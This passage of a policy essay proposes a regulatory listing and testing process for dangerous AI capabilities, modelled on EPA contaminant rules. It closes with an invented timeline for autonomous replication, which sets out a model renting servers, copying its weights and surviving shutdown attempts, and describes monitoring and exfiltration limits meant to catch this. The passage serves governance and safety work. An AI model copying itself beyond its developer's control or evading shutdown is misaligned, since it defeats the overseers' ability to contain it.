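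Lists can also excuse inaction. A regulator can point to an entry as proof that it is dealing with a problem, as EPA did with microplastics before it declined to require testing for them. Deadlines make that excuse harder to sustain. A developer can treat any unlisted capability as safe. To counter this, the law could state that absence from the list is no defense and let the government act on an unlisted capability in an emergency. EPA can already regulate contaminants it has never listed.

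### Required testing

The board can compare results only if developers run the same tests under similar conditions. Each report would have to give the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. A minimum number of attempts matters because rare successes are easy to miss. To be 95 percent confident that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

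Outsiders should do some of the testing, alongside developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), includes "embedded evaluators" among five principles for AI legislation. These are outside experts who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could see whether a developer's testers had really tried, which is hard to judge from a written report.

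The perchlorate rule would be costly partly because so many water systems would have to test. AI evaluators could keep costs down by testing the few most capable models first. If those models failed despite a serious effort to get them to succeed, developers of weaker models could skip the test unless they had trained their models specifically for that kind of task.

### What happens when a deadline passes

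When EPA misses a deadline, utilities can carry on as before. For perchlorate, that meant years without a national limit, which benefited those who would have had to pay to meet one. Automatic interim measures would change this incentive for AI developers. If the board had not decided within 180 days, precautions would apply to every model that might have the capability, and a developer that wanted them lifted would have a reason to supply good evidence quickly.

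The measures should be mild enough for people to tolerate while the board is still unsure. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, they might be closer monitoring, gradual release and the ability to withdraw access at short notice. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would have to wait, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. OpenAI set a partial precedent in August 2026, when it slowed some of its work over Astra before the evidence was conclusive.

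Waiting would hurt open developers. At the current rate of progress, METR's time horizon roughly triples in six months, so a delayed model could be out of date by the time its weights were released. The board could exempt models no more capable than those already available to download, since publishing another one would add little danger.

The default could also tempt board members who want stricter rules than they can justify to avoid deciding and leave the interim measures in place. Both developers and members of the public should therefore be able to ask a court to order a decision, as NRDC did with perchlorate. The court would set a deadline but leave the outcome to the board.

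Automatic measures might make the office reluctant to list anything, much as EPA became warier of deciding to regulate once it could not reverse such a decision. The board should therefore be free to reverse its decisions when the evidence changes, as long as it publishes its reasons.

Large companies could still capture the process. They know the most about their models, and governments need their help to design tests. They also lobby, and Barnett expects them to lobby more as they grow richer. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

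Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that approving models one at a time makes capture likely. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, so approvals would depend on unprincipled judgments made under heavy commercial pressure. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. A board that sets thresholds could also be captured. Publishing dissenting opinions and barring members from holding shares in AI companies would help. An automatic default would help more, because a company that wanted to prevent action would have to win a decision instead of merely delaying one.

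### Review when capabilities improve

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that developers report at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), whenever they increase "effective compute" by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's early framework used a similar trigger, calling for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

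A fixed amount of raw computing power works less well as a trigger for reporting. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reporting should apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that officials should be able to change the figure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. If the figure had stayed at 10²⁶, the trigger would have missed these models.

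Better training methods explain part of the problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, two and a half years reduces 10²⁶ operations to

10²⁶ ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

which is below the figure of 10²⁵ that the EU's AI Act uses.

A better rule would require retesting when a model's time horizon doubles, when its loss falls by a set amount, or when someone publishes a tool that clearly improves performance on a listed task. Using several measures makes the rule harder to game. If progress slowed, developers would test less often without a change in the law. The rule would keep a quarterly report in case all the measures missed something.

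Hastings-Woodhouse also wants reporting to start well below the level at which development would have to stop. The size of this gap depends on how slowly the institutions work. In the seven-stage process, the board and the developers have about nine months from listing to a threshold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow in that period by

2^(9 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 5.7 times

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 60 hours, and a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches that length. Reporting would have to begin when the model's time horizon is about 11 hours. Time horizons are only a rough guide to danger, but this example shows why an institution that acts slowly needs reporting to start well before a model becomes dangerous.

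### How many listings would be false alarms

An early trigger produces false alarms. How many depends on the share of nominated capabilities that are truly dangerous (b), the chance that screening lists a dangerous one (s), and the chance that it lists a harmless one (f):

share of false alarms = f(1 − b) ÷ [sb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose the office receives 100 distinct nominations and lists 80 percent of the dangerous capabilities and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Nobody knows the actual values for AI.

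| Dangerous capabilities among 100 nominations | Dangerous ones listed | Harmless ones listed | False alarms as a share of listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 37% |

Even with fairly accurate screening, most listings are false alarms unless dangerous capabilities are common among the nominations. Similarly, EPA has decided not to regulate 39 of the 45 contaminants on which it has made a determination. Some of those 39 may cause harm that EPA considered too rare for a national rule, so they may not all be false alarms in the same sense.

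Testing removes many of the mistakes. Suppose that, in the middle row, testing confirms 90 percent of the dangerous capabilities and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the harmless ones. The board would then set thresholds for about nine capabilities, of which seven would be dangerous. Screening or testing would have missed almost three of the original ten dangerous capabilities. The calculation treats errors at the two stages as independent, which is generous, because a danger that screeners overlook may also be hard to test for.

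Stricter screening would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous capabilities. If the office listed only 60 percent of the dangerous capabilities and 10 percent of the harmless ones, the middle row would have 15 listings instead of 26, and the office would miss four dangerous capabilities instead of two.

Whether the extra listings are worthwhile depends on their cost. Suppose that testing one listed capability across the industry costs $20 million. In the middle row, about 31 percent of listings are dangerous, so testing is justified if early warning of a dangerous capability is worth at least $65 million on average. In the top row, where 8 percent are dangerous, early warning would have to be worth about $265 million. State laws define catastrophic property damage as more than $1 billion, so testing in the top row would be justified if early warning prevented one such disaster for roughly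 every four dangerous capabilities listed.

These probabilities are guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object. But they do not have to support a permanent restriction, because a false alarm leads mainly to testing and at worst to temporary precautions. After a few years, the office could base the probabilities on its own record instead. It should publish that record, because people may stop taking a list seriously if most of its entries turn out not to be hazards and they did not expect this from the start.

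### Autonomous replication, stage by stage

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Kraprayoon and colleagues named it among the capabilities that companies were already testing for in 2024, and OpenAI has it on watch as a Research Category. The events and dates below are invented, on the assumption that the process is in force by January 2027.

| Date | Stage | What happens |
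|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | Nomination | A developer reports that its model rented a server and started a copy of itself in a simulated test |
| February 10 | Screening and listing | The office lists the capability |
| March 12 | Initial duties | Developers hand over existing results |
| May 11 | Required testing | Results of the common tests are due |
| August 9 | Decision due | The board fails to agree |
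| August 10 | Interim measures | Precautions begin automatically |
| November 9 | Decision | The board votes to set a threshold |
| February 7, 2028 | Threshold | The threshold and its safeguards become binding |

At screening, the office would have to consider that a model able to copy itself might, as Barnett notes, spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm. But if a dangerous one got out, shutting it down could be extremely difficult. Barnett cites a RAND report on disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even this might not work. The harm is plausible and probably irreversible, which is enough for a listing.

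The entry would cover any model that can set up a copy of itself and keep it running on computers its developer does not control, whether it rents them or breaks into them. The working group would have to answer the questions that Mengesha and colleagues ask about a model that escapes to rented computers: who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it. In their pilot study, the researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. The figure is tentative because they rated so few capabilities, but it suggests that a single gap could ruin the response.

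The common test might have five steps: getting money or an account, obtaining a server, copying the weights, starting the copy and surviving an attempt to shut it down. It would have to take place on a sealed network, given what happened when misconfigured tests gave models internet access. If a model succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five in

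0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent

of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 90 percent, it completes all five in 59 percent. Steady improvement at the separate steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the whole ability, and developers should report results for each step as well as the total.

In the invented timeline, the best model completes all five steps in 8 percent of attempts. Some board members think the simulated server company was too easy to fool. Others think 8 percent is already too high for a model that could try thousands of times. A dispute like this could have delayed a chemical limit for years, but here the interim measures begin the next day.

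Developers of models that might have the ability would have to withhold the weights, monitor internal use and limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte. Copying that much takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives staff more time to notice a theft. Compression could shorten both times. Server companies would get a contact at the office for reporting suspicious customers.

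By November, the board has results from a more realistic test. It votes to set the threshold at a 1 percent success rate on the full test, low enough to leave some margin for tools that nobody has built yet. It also specifies the safeguards in advance, so that no developer reaches the threshold before anyone has decided what must follow, as happened with Astra. The interim measures stay in force until the threshold becomes binding.

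The whole process takes 13 months, compared with 68 years for PFOA. Even so, time horizons would grow about twelvefold in those 13 months if the growth rate METR reported continued, so developers would have to keep repeating the test while the board deliberated.

Suppose that by 2029 server companies check their customers' identities so thoroughly that models almost never obtain a server, even with better tools. A developer could ask the board to remove the entry, and the board would have 60 days to respond. It might reasonably refuse if models could still break into unmonitored computers. If it agreed, the test would remain on file, and the capability would return to the list as soon as a model passed it.
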